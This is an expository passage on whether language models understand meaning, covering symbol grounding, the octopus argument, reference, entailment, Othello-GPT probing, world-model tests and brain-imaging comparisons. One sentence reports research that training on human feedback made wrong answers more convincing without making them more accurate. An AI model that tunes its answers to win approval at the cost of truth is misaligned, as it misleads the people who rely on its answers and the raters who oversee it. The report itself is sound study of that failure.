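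Lupyan was commenting on an article by Richard Futrell and Kyle Mahowald in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, which argues that linguists can learn from language models. Bolhuis, Moro and colleagues (2025) took the opposite side in *Large language models are not about natural language*. In their view, human language is a system in the mind that builds hierarchical structures, in which phrases contain other phrases, and these structures determine meaning. They argue that language models analyse flat strings of words without forming such structures, and that in their present form the models may imitate human language but can never have it.

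Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, argue that we can't assume a system trained on strings can represent only strings. Children learn from a stream of sound, and nobody concludes that they can represent only sound. Experiments are needed to find out whether a model forms hierarchical structures. Futrell and Mahowald cite studies that found such structures in models' hidden states, and others that changed those states to see how the output depended on them. They concede that these structures can be wrong and don't always generalise as people's do.

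The two sides also disagree about "impossible" languages, whose rules depend on counting words, such as putting "not" after the third word of every sentence. Bolhuis and colleagues argue that models, unlike children, learn these as easily as real languages. Futrell and Mahowald reply that in a study Mahowald worked on, every impossible version of English was harder for models to learn than the real one. They add that adults in one experiment learned an impossible version of Italian about as well as real Italian. The answer matters for whether models can explain how children learn, but much less for whether they understand English, since a learner who could also pick up impossible languages might still understand English.

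Futrell and Mahowald find it hard to maintain that the best current models "do not understand language at all", even if the models understand it differently from people. This is consistent with Mahowald's 2022 warning against taking fluent speech for fluent thought, because knowing how a language works is different from thinking well about what it describes. GPT-3's sentence about feathers, for example, was good English but contained a mistake about feathers.

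Some of those who still deny that models understand give reasons that don't depend on models' failures. Fenoglio argues that making a claim means committing oneself to it, so that others can challenge it, demand reasons and hold the speaker responsible. Only people occupy that position in a conversation with a model, so only people can make its output correct or incorrect. Fenoglio acknowledges that no behaviour could satisfy his condition, though he leaves open whether future institutions could give machines such a position. His account explains who has to answer for a model's statements better than it explains how the model produces them, so one can accept it and still think that a model works out where Alice will look for her glasses.

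In *Language Models Model Language*, Borchmann (2025) thinks that whether a model understands is irrelevant to how good it is. On this view, a model that uses "justice" correctly has mastered how the word relates to "law", "crime" and thousands of others, and we need not ask whether it really understands the word, just as nobody asks whether a calculator really understands addition. This is enough for someone who only wants correct use, but not for anyone who thinks that words also have to connect to something besides other words.

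## Can meaning be learned from text alone?

A dictionary explains words with other words. That works for someone who already knows most of them, but a person who knows no Chinese and has only a dictionary written entirely in Chinese will look up one unknown word and find several more. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad used this example in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990) to ask how symbols in a computer could mean anything to the computer itself. *Symbol Emergence in Robotics* (2015) mentions that he compared the endless search to a merry-go-round.

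### The dictionary and the octopus

If a dictionary defines a zib as a young dax and a dax as an adult zib, and has no other entries, a reader can learn that zibs grow into daxes but can't tell whether they are calves and cows or saplings and oaks. Harnad thought that some symbols must get their meaning from a connection to the world. Otherwise, their meaning is "parasitic on the meanings in our heads", a phrase that *Not Cheating on the Turing Test* (2022) repeats.

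According to *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023), Harnad's solution was that a system should learn to tell sensory inputs apart and sort them into categories, attach a basic set of symbols to those categories, and build the rest by combining symbols. Even Harnad didn't require a separate experience for every word. Someone who can recognise horses and stripes can learn "zebra" from the description "a horse with stripes", without seeing a zebra.

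People often merge Harnad's argument with Searle's Chinese room, as *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) does. But Mollo and Millière (2023) point out in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that Harnad had a narrower target, programs that manipulate symbols by rules. He hoped that neural networks would supply the link to perception. Language models are neural networks, but those trained only on text lack that link, so they have the same problem.

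The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020) that a language model can't learn meaning because it trains on form alone. Form is their term for the observable marks of language. Meaning, as *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) summarises their view, is the relation between a form and the communicative intention it serves. For example, someone who says "It's cold in here" may want the listener to close a window, though the sentence doesn't mention one.

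"Climbing towards NLU" illustrates its argument with a thought experiment about an octopus. Two English speakers live on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable and becomes good at predicting what each will say, though it has never seen anything on land. It then cuts the cable and starts answering in place of one of the speakers. It handles small talk well. When the other speaker describes a catapult she has built for coconuts, vague praise is an adequate reply. Then a bear attacks her, and she asks how to make a weapon from some sticks. The octopus can't help because it doesn't know what "bear" and "stick" refer to.

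The octopus has never encountered a bear, but it has also learned from only two people's messages, which may never have mentioned bears. Current assistants give sensible answers to requests for help with a bear, and their training text contains plenty of advice about bears. This suggests that a lack of text explains much of the octopus's failure. Bender and Koller could still reply that an assistant only passes on what people who knew about bears wrote down.

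In 2021, Bender, Timnit Gebru and two co-authors gave this view its best-known slogan by calling language models "stochastic parrots". Stochastic means random, and the phrase describes a model that joins words according to how likely they are to occur together, without reference to what they mean. It sums up the earlier argument without adding a new one. In their chapter of *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, published the same year, Potts, Icard and colleagues wrote that even the best models lapsed into incoherence that suggested they were parrots, but they thought it premature to rule out understanding in future models. Models are more coherent now, but that can't refute Bender and Koller, whose argument would apply even to a model that was always coherent.

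### Meaning as a place in a network

In *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022), Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill reply that much of a concept's meaning is its role among other concepts. Many phrases refer to nothing, and Borchmann, who cites the paper, gives the examples "perpetual motion machine" and "king of San Francisco". Nobody has perceived a perpetual motion machine, but people understand the phrase because they know how it relates to energy, friction and failed inventions. If relations like these make up meaning, a model could learn some of it from text. Piantadosi and Hill add that finding out whether it has requires examining how the model's internal states relate to one another, because the training data and objective can't settle the question.

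The weak point is that "motion" and "machine" do refer to things. Borchmann draws on the linguist Witold Mańczak, who compared a language to mathematics: speakers can define most words using other words, but have to take a few as given, like axioms. That is close to Harnad's position, and it leaves open how a model would learn what the undefined words mean.

A bigger network helps. If we add to the dictionary that daxes give milk, a reader who knows what milk is can rule out oaks. But the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that even a complete set of relations may not determine what a word refers to. He imagined a planet called Twin Earth, where the liquid in the rivers looks and tastes like water but is chemically different. Before anyone knows chemistry, people on both planets say the same things about "water" and draw the same conclusions from them, but they are talking about different liquids.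 Piantadosi and Hill can accept this, since they claim only that models capture important aspects of meaning.

### A name one has only heard

Putnam's example also suggests that reference doesn't depend on what a speaker knows. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, apply this idea to language models. In their example, a logic student called Luke has read one sentence about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, which wrongly credits him with proving that arithmetic is incomplete. Luke texts this claim to a friend. His message is a false statement about Peano, since Kurt Gödel proved the result. Luke's word "Peano" therefore refers to Peano, although the one thing Luke believes about him is true of Gödel.

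If ants happened to trace Luke's sentence about Peano in the sand, it wouldn't be about anyone. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that Luke's sentence is about Peano because Luke belongs to a community of speakers whose use of the name goes back to Peano, much as a chain of speakers connects the name "Napoleon" to Napoleon. People also rely on experts to settle what their words refer to. Someone who can't tell an elm from a beech can still point at an elm and falsely call it a beech, because "beech" refers to the trees that experts call beeches.

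A language model learns from text with the same history. Mandelkern and Linzen conclude that its words can refer to things despite its lack of experience, and that whether they do depends on whether the model belongs to the community of speakers. They don't claim to have settled this. One objection is that a speaker must at least implicitly intend to use a word as others do, and it is unclear whether a model can intend anything. They leave that open, but warn against demanding more of models than of children, who refer to things without having thought about reference.

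They also imagine Izzy, who has lived in a sensory deprivation chamber since birth and communicates only through text on a screen. Izzy learns to chat normally, and they expect most people to accept him as a member of the speech community. But people may accept him partly because he is a human who wants to get out of the chamber, so the example may not apply to a model.

The conclusion also doesn't imply that a model understands the words it uses. The name "Peano" in a printed encyclopedia refers to Peano, but nobody thinks that the encyclopedia understands it. Mandelkern and Linzen ask only whether a model's words refer to things, whereas Bender and Koller asked whether a model could learn what words refer to. A model's words could refer to things even if the model couldn't learn what those things are.

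### A purpose acquired in training

Mollo and Millière think that a model's internal state can be about something in the world if it carries information about that thing and training favoured it for carrying that information. A fuel gauge meets similar conditions, because its needle normally moves with the fuel level and someone built it for that purpose. It is therefore wrong when it shows full and the tank is empty. A tree's rings also vary with its age, but showing its age isn't their function, so an odd ring isn't a mistake.

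Text can satisfy the first condition, since what people write depends partly on how things are. The second is harder to satisfy, because training on prediction favours whatever helps to predict text, true or false. Mollo and Millière argue that later training on feedback can satisfy it if people reward true answers, because this strengthens the internal states that track the facts. They think ordinary prediction can do the same in some cases.

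However, raters can only reward what they believe to be true. In experiments by Wen and colleagues, training on human feedback made wrong answers more convincing without making answers correct more often. Such training favours answers that raters approve of, so on this theory the model's states may be about approval as much as about the facts. The argument is stronger when the feedback depends on the facts themselves.

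### What assertions reveal

Bender and Koller also imagined a learner that has all the Java programs on GitHub but has never seen one run. They argued that it could never learn what the programs do. They conceded that programmers also write tests, which state what result the code should give. A programmer who writes "x = 3" may add a line asserting that x equals 3. Since programmers mostly write assertions they expect to be true, the text reveals something about what the code does. Ordinary sentences may do the same if people mostly say what they believe.

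In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) worked out how much a learner can learn from such clues. They gave the learner more help than any real text would, by letting it ask whether any two expressions have the same value in a given context and always giving it the right answer. To succeed, the learner must produce representations that later show which expressions are equal, without further questions.

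If every expression has the same value wherever it occurs, as in simple arithmetic, a learner can always succeed. It goes through all possible strings in a fixed order, shortest first, and stops at the first one that equals the expression. For both "2+6" and "5+3" it stops at "8", which shows that they are equal.

If an expression's value depends on context, the learner can fail. Suppose a language contains a secret number, which may be infinite, and an expression that is true whenever the number in the surrounding program is smaller than the secret one. The learner checks whether this expression equals "True" for 10, 1,000 and a million, and it always does. The secret number could be infinite, or it could be a million and one. No finite number of checks can rule out a finite secret number larger than those tested, so the learner will be wrong in some context.

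The proof is correct, but it sets a very high standard, because a single mistake anywhere counts as failure. For numbers up to a million, about 20 well-chosen questions would be enough to find where the answers change. A person who could run the programs but not look up the secret number would also be stuck. Merrill and colleagues don't claim to have proved anything about English, though they expect it to be harder than code, since what a word like "that" refers to can depend on things outside the text.

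Wu, Merrill and colleagues (2022), in *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning*, tried a similar task with real networks. They trained a small network of GPT-2's design on equations between logical formulas, such as "true and false = false or false". They then trained a simple classifier to predict from the network's internal states whether two new formulas had the same value. It was right 98.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When they changed the language so that a symbol's value could depend on its surroundings, accuracy fell to 79.9%. The classifier also did no better than chance unless the training text included equations in which a formula equals itself, presumably because the network otherwise had too little evidence to learn what "=" means.

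### Reading entailment off probabilities

One sentence entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022), in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, proved that a perfect model's probabilities can reveal this relation, given certain assumptions about speakers. In the simplest version, speakers choose at random among the sentences they believe. Then sentence $x$ entails sentence $y$ exactly when

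$$P(xy) = P(xx),$$

which means that a speaker who has said $x$ is as likely to continue with $y$ as to repeat $x$.

Suppose a language has three sentences: "John has no cats", "John has a cat" and "John has at least two cats". A third of its speakers believe he has no cats, a third that he has one, and a third that he has two. Speakers in the last group can choose between two sentences they believe, while the others have only one.

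Only the last group says "John has at least two cats". The probability that a speaker says this and then "John has a cat" is 1/3 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/12. The probability of saying "John has at least two cats" twice is also 1/12, so having at least two cats entails having a cat.

In the other direction, the probability of "John has a cat" followed by "John has at least two cats" is again 1/12. But speakers who believe John has one cat always repeat "John has a cat", so the probability of that sentence occurring twice is 1/3 + 1/12 = 5/12. These probabilities differ, so having a cat doesn't entail having at least two. A model with the right probabilities therefore contains this piece of logic, although it has learned only from text.

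The probabilities don't reveal what a cat is. If every speaker swapped the words "cat" and "dog", the numbers would stay the same and only their labels would change. The theorem supports the view that text contains relations between meanings, but it doesn't solve Harnad's symbol grounding problem.

Real people don't choose true sentences at random. Someone who has said that John has two cats is unlikely to add that he has a cat, because it tells the listener nothing new. Merrill and colleagues therefore proved a second version for speakers who try to be informative and brief:

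$$\frac{P(xy)}{P(x\,\text{end})} = \frac{P(yy)}{P(y\,\text{end})},$$

where "end" means that the speaker stops. The equation holds when $y$ is as redundant after $x$ as it would be after itself. A later correction adds that sentences that nearly contradict each other can also pass this test.

Counting is a practical way to estimate these probabilities only for very short sentences. By their estimate, it needs about $10^{10}$ training sentences for four-word sentences, roughly as many as GPT-3 had, and about $10^{17}$ for ten-word sentences. A language model can generalise instead of counting, but the test uses the probability of saying the same sentence twice in a row. Such repetition is so rare that training does little to make a model estimate its probability well.

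Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, applied the second test to models from GPT-2 to Llama 2. On general collections of sentence pairs, the test detected entailment clearly better than chance, and it worked better on models that predicted text better. But the theory predicted that sentences entailed by earlier ones would be less likely, and they tended to be more likely.

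The assumption that speakers avoid redundancy seems to be wrong. People repeat themselves for emphasis, like the restaurant reviewer who complained about a lemon in a beer and added "Not an orange- a lemon." They also sum up and draw conclusions. In samples from six sources, between 0.24% and 1.88% of sentences were entailed by the five before them, while speakers who avoided redundancy would produce such sentences less than 0.01% of the time. Errors in the models' probabilities could also explain the reversal. Either way, the probabilities contain information about entailment, but the theory doesn't correctly describe how it gets there.

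### What images, tools and results add

Bender and Koller's claim was about training that "only uses form". Many current assistants also learn from images, use tools and receive rewards for correct results, so the argument no longer applies to them as it stands.

Images connect "apple" with the look of apples, which is part of what Harnad wanted. But they don't let a model pick up an apple or bite it to find out whether it is ripe. Searle would add that an image reaches the model as more numbers. Mollo and Millière think that images and a body are neither necessary nor sufficient for words to refer to things, because on their theory reference depends on why training favoured an internal state.

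Tools let a model do something and find out what happens. *Agentic Large Language Models* (Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines agents as systems that act, observe the effects and use this feedback to adapt. If the tool is a web search, the feedback is mostly more text. If the model runs a program, the output depends on what the program does, which the learner with the Java code could never see.

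Reinforcement learning goes further, because the result changes the model's weights. Bender and Koller called such tests a weak form of grounding, and developers make them the training target when they reward code that passes. Mollo and Millière's second condition also seems to hold, since training favours whatever in the model helps it write working code. The case that current models have learned meaning is therefore strong for programming. It is weaker for "apple", and weaker still for "grief", where the feedback comes mainly from what people write and what raters like. Developers usually change several things at once, so it is hard to tell how much each kind of training contributes.

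### Which disagreements are about facts

Suppose a model trained only on text has learned every relation between "cat" and other words. Piantadosi and Hill would say that it has much of the meaning of "cat". Mandelkern and Linzen would probably say that its word "cat" refers to cats, while Bender and Koller would say that it has learned no meaning at all. They could all agree about what the model does and what is inside it, and still disagree about this, because they use "meaning" for different things. More experiments wouldn't settle which use is right.

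But Bender and Koller also made the empirical claim that a system without grounding couldn't even behave as if it understood. Whether that is true depends on how much of what people know about the world a learner can recover from a realistic amount of text. The results on entailment suggest that it can recover some logical relations. Facts too obvious to write down may be harder to recover. Keller and Eisenmann describe a study in which models made mistakes in stories about a transparent bag. The models seemed to lack the fact that a person could see what was inside, and many of the mistakes disappeared when the story stated it.

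Casto, Fedorenko and colleagues (2026) report in *What Does It Mean to Understand Language?* that researchers still disagree about which kinds of meaning the statistics of language can capture. They cite evidence that models without grounding struggle to represent how things feel and how people handle them. They also compare early models such as GPT-2 to the brain's language areas, which respond as strongly to "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" as to a plausible sentence. They hypothesise that people understand language deeply only when these areas pass information to other parts of the brain, which build a model of the people, objects and places described. Researchers can look inside a language model to investigate whether training on text can produce something that does the same job.

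## Does predicting text well require a model of the world?

Some language model developers think that training on text is bound to produce a model of what the text describes. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, made this case to Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia the day after GPT-4 came out. In the transcript, *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023), he imagines a detective novel with a complicated plot and many clues. On the last page, the detective gathers everyone to reveal the culprit, and the next word is the culprit's name. Predicting that word takes some grasp of the plot, so Sutskever argued that a model that predicts better also understands more.

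Geoffrey Hinton, who taught Sutskever and helped to develop neural networks, gives the same answer to people who call chatbots glorified autocomplete. In a 2023 *New Yorker* profile, he says that to be really good at predicting the next word, "you have to understand what's being said". He was impressed when ChatGPT explained a joke he had written, "Fox News is an oxy moron". ChatGPT first took the joke to be about fake news, but when he pointed out the space before "moron", it said the joke meant that the channel was addictive, like the drug OxyContin.

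The blog post *I disagree with Geoff Hinton regarding “glorified autocomplete”* (2023) reports that its writer does a lot of glorified autocomplete in research meetings. If people can make useful remarks without thinking about the problem, a good continuation doesn't prove that anyone has thought about it. Hinton could answer that he was talking about being really good at prediction, and that there is a limit to how well anyone can predict without thinking.

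### What perfect prediction would take

The argument combines two claims. The first is that perfect prediction would require a model of whatever the text describes. The second is that training produces such a model, and not just a large collection of shortcuts, even though it never gets near perfect prediction.

The claim about perfect prediction is hard to deny. A model couldn't name the culprit in every possible novel by relying on stock phrases, and a table covering all those novels would be as impossibly large as Block's. But even a perfect predictor only has to represent differences that affect the text. If two situations always lead to the same words, telling them apart doesn't improve a model's predictions.

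Sutskever thinks very little is invisible in this way. Networks trained without images can report that red is more like orange than like blue, because visual facts slowly leak into what people write. A person hears only a billion or two words in a lifetime and needs eyes to learn about colour, whereas a network can learn about it from trillions of words. He calls this an exchange rate between text and other sources of information.

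The claim about training is less secure, because it depends on how much the training rewards a grasp of the plot. Suppose a novel has 100,000 tokens and five equally likely suspects. A model that can't solve the mystery gives the right name a probability of 0.2, for a loss of $\log_2 5$, or about 2.3 bits. Solving the mystery removes that loss once. If the model instead got slightly better at predicting commas and reduced its average loss by a thousandth of a bit per token, the total reduction over the book would be 100 bits, more than 40 times as much.

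This understates how much following the plot improves prediction, since knowing who is in the room and who is lying helps to predict dialogue throughout the book. But simpler tricks can provide some of the same improvement. A model could pick the least suspicious character, or its training data might include a review that gives away the ending. Experiments are needed to determine whether training produces a model of the situation or a set of such tricks.

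Before the first GPT, OpenAI trained a network to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. One of its artificial neurons learned to track whether a review was positive or negative, without being given sentiment labels. This result encouraged Sutskever. But sentiment is a single quantity, and a model of a situation has to represent many things and how they affect one another.

### A network that had only seen moves

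Board games make good tests because researchers know the exact state of the game. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) chose Othello, in which two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board. Each new disc must trap at least one opposing disc in a line between itself and another disc of the same colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. The legal moves therefore depend on how all the earlier moves changed the board.

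Othello-GPT was a small network trained to predict the next move in a game of Othello from the earlier moves. Its vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square that is empty at the start. The network was not given the board, the rules, or the fact that C4 is next to B4. One version was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on roughly 112,000 championship games.

The version trained on random games almost always predicted a legal move. To check that it hadn't memorised the games, Li and colleagues trained another network without any game that opened with C5, which removed a quarter of all possible games. This second network made an illegal prediction only 0.02% of the time.

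They then looked for the board in the network's hidden states, using classifiers called probes. A probe takes the hidden state after some sequence of moves and classifies a given square as empty, black or white. A linear probe can only take fixed weighted sums of the numbers in the hidden state, while a nonlinear probe is a small neural network. The table gives each probe's error rate at its best layer. Always predicting "empty" would give an error rate of about 47%.

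| Othello-GPT version | Illegal predictions | Squares misread, linear probe | Squares misread, nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 93.29% | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Championship games | 5.17% | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Random games | 0.01% | 20.4% | 1.7% |

The nonlinear probe could read nearly the whole board from the version trained on random games. Li and colleagues concluded that the network stored the board in a complicated, nonlinear form, partly because they had trained their probes to identify each disc as black or white. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) reports that a linear probe works well on the same network if it is trained to identify whether each disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent. That distinction is more useful for predicting a legal move, and it doesn't match colour, because a black disc belongs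 to the player about to move on one turn and to the opponent on the next.

### Changing the board inside the network

A successful probe shows that a hidden state contains some information, but not that the network uses it. It is easier to read too much into the success of a powerful probe. The moves determine the board, so a strong enough probe could work out the board from any complete record of the moves, even if the network had never done so. Probes also beat the constant guess on the untrained network, which can't play.

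Li and colleagues therefore changed the hidden states to see what happened to the predictions. Suppose the probe reads a white disc on E6. They adjusted the hidden state in small steps until the probe read a black disc there, using the rule

$$x' = x - \alpha \frac{\partial L(\text{probe}(x), B')}{\partial x}.$$

Here $x$ is the hidden state, $B'$ is the board they wanted the probe to read, $L$ measures how far the probe's reading is from that board, and $\alpha$ is the step size. They repeated this in the later layers, which would otherwise have restored the old board from earlier information, and let the network finish its prediction. The input list of moves was unchanged. If the network relied on the board in its hidden states, its predicted moves should now be legal for a position with a black disc on E6.

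The network's new predictions were mostly legal on the altered board. Li and colleagues compared its top predictions with the legal moves in 1,000 positions, and counted every move it wrongly included or left out. It averaged 0.12 mistakes per position, compared with 2.68 for the predictions made before the change. On another 1,000 boards that no legal game could reach, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. These impossible boards are the stronger test, because the network can't have learned habits for positions that never occur.

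The finding has held up in other networks. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, and found that they learned very similar features of the board. Predicting sequences can therefore produce a world model that the network uses. But Othello is an unusually favourable case, since the board determines exactly which moves are legal, and random games cover a huge variety of positions.

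### Right turns on a wrong map

Predicting legal moves is, by itself, weak evidence that a network has a world model. In a version of Connect Four with a board 1,000 rows high, a move is legal as long as its column isn't full. A program that picks one of the seven columns at random can't make an illegal move in the first 1,000 turns, even though it keeps no record of the board.

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Keyon Vafa and colleagues propose a stricter test. They trained networks on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in New York. Two routes can lead to the same corner, and the possible ways from there to a given destination don't depend on which route the taxi took. A network with a coherent map should therefore allow the same continuations after both routes. A test that checks only the next turn can miss an inconsistency, because the network might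 allow the same next turn after both routes but different turns after that.

The network trained on random routes scored 100% when Vafa and colleagues compared only the next turn, but 50% when they compared longer continuations. It could give legal directions while treating one corner as two different places. The map they drew from another network's directions contained streets that don't exist.

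An incoherent map matters most when something unexpected happens. Vafa and colleagues sometimes replaced the network's chosen turn with another legal one, as if a road were closed. When they did this on 1% of turns, a network trained on the shortest routes completed about two-thirds of its journeys, down from nearly 100%. The network trained on random routes did much better.

They ran the same tests on Li and colleagues' Othello networks. The version trained on random games passed and still played almost perfectly after forced moves, but the version trained on championship games failed immediately. This may be only because it had far fewer games to learn from. However, expert games, like shortest routes, also cover only a small part of what is possible. If a shortcut works within that part, training does little to make a network learn the whole board or map. The text people write also covers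 only a small part of what is possible, although there is vastly more of it.

### Orbits without gravity

Even when a network accurately predicts a simple physical system, it can be unclear what the network has learned. Johannes Kepler described the shape of planetary orbits decades before Isaac Newton explained them by a force. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and colleagues asked whether a network trained to predict the positions of planets would also learn the force that explains their orbits. The network was about the size of GPT-2 and, according to *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), was trained on 20 billion tokens.

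Its predictions were excellent. To find out what lay behind them, Vafa and colleagues trained it a little further to output the force on a planet, using only a small set of examples. A few examples fit many different rules, so the way a network extrapolates from them reveals which rules come easily to it. A network that already worked with something like Newton's law should quickly have arrived at

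$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2},$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant. Vafa and colleagues used a program to search for the formula that best matched the network's answers, and it returned a nonsensical law.

One way to see how this could happen is to note that an orbit has a simple shape. If a planet feels only the pull of its sun, its distance from the sun at angle $\theta$ is

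$$r = \frac{p}{1 + e\cos(\theta - \theta_0)},$$

where $p$, $e$ and $\theta_0$ set the size, the elongation and the direction of the ellipse. Three observed positions are normally enough to work out these three numbers, and Kepler's rule that the planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times then tells us when it will be where. Someone who knew only this could predict the orbit perfectly without ever thinking of a force. The difference would show if a passing star disturbed the planet, because the ellipse would no longer fit.

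*From Kepler to Newton* uses the same contrast, between a geometric fit that predicts what happens next and a law that explains why. It links what a network learns to its inductive biases, the assumptions built into its design and training. So perfect prediction of some data requires only a model good enough for those data, and there may be several. Training does not select for the one that would also work elsewhere unless the data include cases where the others fail.

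That makes variety in the training data important, and large language models are trained on far more varied data than a network trained only on orbits. Their data also includes physics textbooks, so they can learn Newton's law as something people write about. So although the orbit experiment shows that accurate predictions of planets wouldn't be enough to prove that an assistant had learned the law, it doesn't show that an assistant lacks it.

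### Looking inside a commercial assistant

Nobody can list every fact that a large language model would have to represent, so researchers investigate particular answers. Keller and Eisenmann review this work, including a method called circuit tracing, and conclude that language models contain circuits that support reasoning in several steps. The best-known examples come from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a 2025 study of Claude 3.5 Haiku by Anthropic's own researchers. They replaced parts of the model with a more readable imitation made of features that each tend to be active for a recognisable concept. They then mapped how the features influenced one another and checked the map by changing features in the original model.

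When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered "Austin". It could have produced this answer just by associating the two cities. The researchers found that features for Texas became active in an intermediate step, and when they replaced these with features for California, the answer changed to "Sacramento". This is the same kind of evidence as the altered disc on E6. They also found a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so both the fact that Dallas is in Texas and the direct association between the cities contributed to the answer.

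In another example, the model had to write a second line that rhymed with "grab it". Features for "rabbit" were active before it started the line, and the line ended with "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed those features, the model wrote a different line that ended with "habit". Training scores one token at a time, but a model can still prepare for a later token if that improves its predictions.

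The researchers also traced how the model added 36 and 59. One set of features estimated the size of the answer, while another computed its last digit, 5, from the last digits of the two numbers. Together they produced 95. It is hard to say whether this is a model of addition or two shortcuts that happen to fit together. Perhaps this distinction is too sharp, and a world model can consist of many local rules, as long as they work together reliably in new cases.

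The study reports serious limits. Its method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts tried, and even those explanations captured only part of the computation. The imitation can also work differently from the original model. These examples, together with the directions that separate impossible sentences from meaningless ones, are good evidence that a large model can represent the content of a text and use it, but they don't show how often it does so.

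### Does it matter if models differ from brains?

Hinton also makes the stronger claim, quoted in R&D World, that people understand language "in much the same way as these large language models". He points out that he introduced a small language model in 1985 as a theory of how people learn what words mean. Some brain research partly supports him. Caucheteux and King compared networks trained on word prediction with recordings of brain activity and found that the two partially converged.

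However, the match could come mostly from the words themselves, since any system that responds to words will respond differently to a sentence about cameras than to one about hospitals. *Large language models poorly capture how word order shapes representations* (Fodor, Murawski and Suzuki, 2026), the brain-imaging study that Dolan reported, used 108 sentences written to separate the effects of words from those of structure. The sentences fall into six groups of 18, and those within a group share much of their vocabulary. One group starts from "The cameraman brought the equipment to the director" and includes "The director brought the cameraman to the equipment", which uses the same words to describe a very different event.

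Thirty people read the sentences in a brain scanner. For every pair of sentences, Fodor and colleagues calculated how similar the two patterns of brain activity were, and how similar the sentences were according to each of a range of computer models, including eight transformers. They then correlated the two sets of similarities. A high correlation means that sentences that are similar according to the model also tend to produce similar brain activity. In a separate experiment, 502 people rated how similar the sentences were in meaning. The table gives the correlations for the 918 pairs within the groups, with brain activity measured in the language areas.

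| Source of the similarities | Correlation with brain activity | Correlation with people's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the word meanings, ignoring order | −0.204 | 0.437 |
| Transformers (average of five) | −0.045 | 0.661 |
| Graph of how the parts of the sentence relate | 0.047 | 0.533 |
| Word meanings sorted by role, such as doer and thing acted on | 0.070 | 0.683 |
| GPT-4, asked to rate the pairs | not tested | 0.838 |

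The transformers matched brain activity better than a plain average of word meanings did, but worse than the two methods that explicitly represent who did what to whom. Their representations of sentences with swapped roles were too similar, judging by both brain activity and people's ratings. This counts against Hinton's claim that models understand language in much the same way as people, at least for the models in the study. The most recent model whose internal layers Fodor and colleagues examined was a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion weights.

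As Fodor and colleagues say, the result doesn't show that the models fail to represent who did what. When they asked GPT-4 directly how similar the sentences were, its answers agreed with people's better than any other method's. They also used GPT-4 to sort the words by role for the method that best matched the brain, and GPT-4 could hardly have done this without distinguishing the roles.

The way they measured similarity helps explain this. For several of the transformers, they averaged the hidden states of all the tokens into one list of numbers and compared these lists. Suppose two lists each have ten numbers, every one either 1 or −1, and differ only in the number that marks whether the director is doing the bringing. Their cosine similarity, the usual measure, is then (9 − 1)/10, or 0.8, so the sentences look very similar. But a later step in the model that uses only that number would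 still distinguish the sentences.

Another difficulty is that people's own ratings had almost no correlation with the brain activity for these pairs. The raters plainly understood the sentences, so a poor match with the scans doesn't by itself show a failure to understand. Fodor and colleagues suggest that the two tasks may have encouraged different kinds of attention, because the raters compared sentences side by side and the people in the scanner read them one at a time. The journal *eLife* assessed an earlier version, *When word order matters* (2025), and called the evidence solid but noted that the sentences were highly controlled.

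It is also unclear which part of the brain a model should resemble. Casto and colleagues place deep understanding outside the language areas, and point out that even severe damage to these areas can leave a person's knowledge and reasoning intact. On their view, how closely a model matches the language areas wouldn't tell us whether it understands deeply. Fodor and colleagues got similar results when they included the rest of the cortex apart from the main visual areas, but a scan of someone reading single sentences may not capture much deeper processing.

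Hinton's two claims therefore need different evidence. Brain scans can test whether models understand language as people do. Whether good prediction requires understanding depends on what a model represents and how it uses those representations, and a model could represent a situation accurately in a form that no brain uses.

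## What do a model's mistakes show about its understanding?

A model's mistakes are also evidence of how it produces its answers. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 an encoded sentence and asked it to move each letter back 12 places in the alphabet. The right answer was "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning." GPT-4 answered "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." This is good English and would make sense in plenty of conversations, but it doesn't match the encoded sentence.

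In *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2024), Kyle Mahowald, Anna Ivanova and colleagues proposed two terms for such cases. Formal competence is knowledge of a language's rules and patterns. Functional competence is the ability to use language for tasks such as reasoning, following a situation or working out what someone believes. They argued that models had largely mastered formal competence but that their functional competence was uneven.

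A system without formal competence would produce strings like "Manchester oldest station is the". A system with only formal competence would write fluent sentences with the wrong content, especially where familiar wording leads away from the right answer. A system that also understood the content would still make mistakes, but mostly on hard tasks. Models' mistakes are now nearly always fluent, so to judge understanding, it matters whether they depend on the difficulty of the task or the familiarity of the wording.

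### When the right answer is an unlikely sentence

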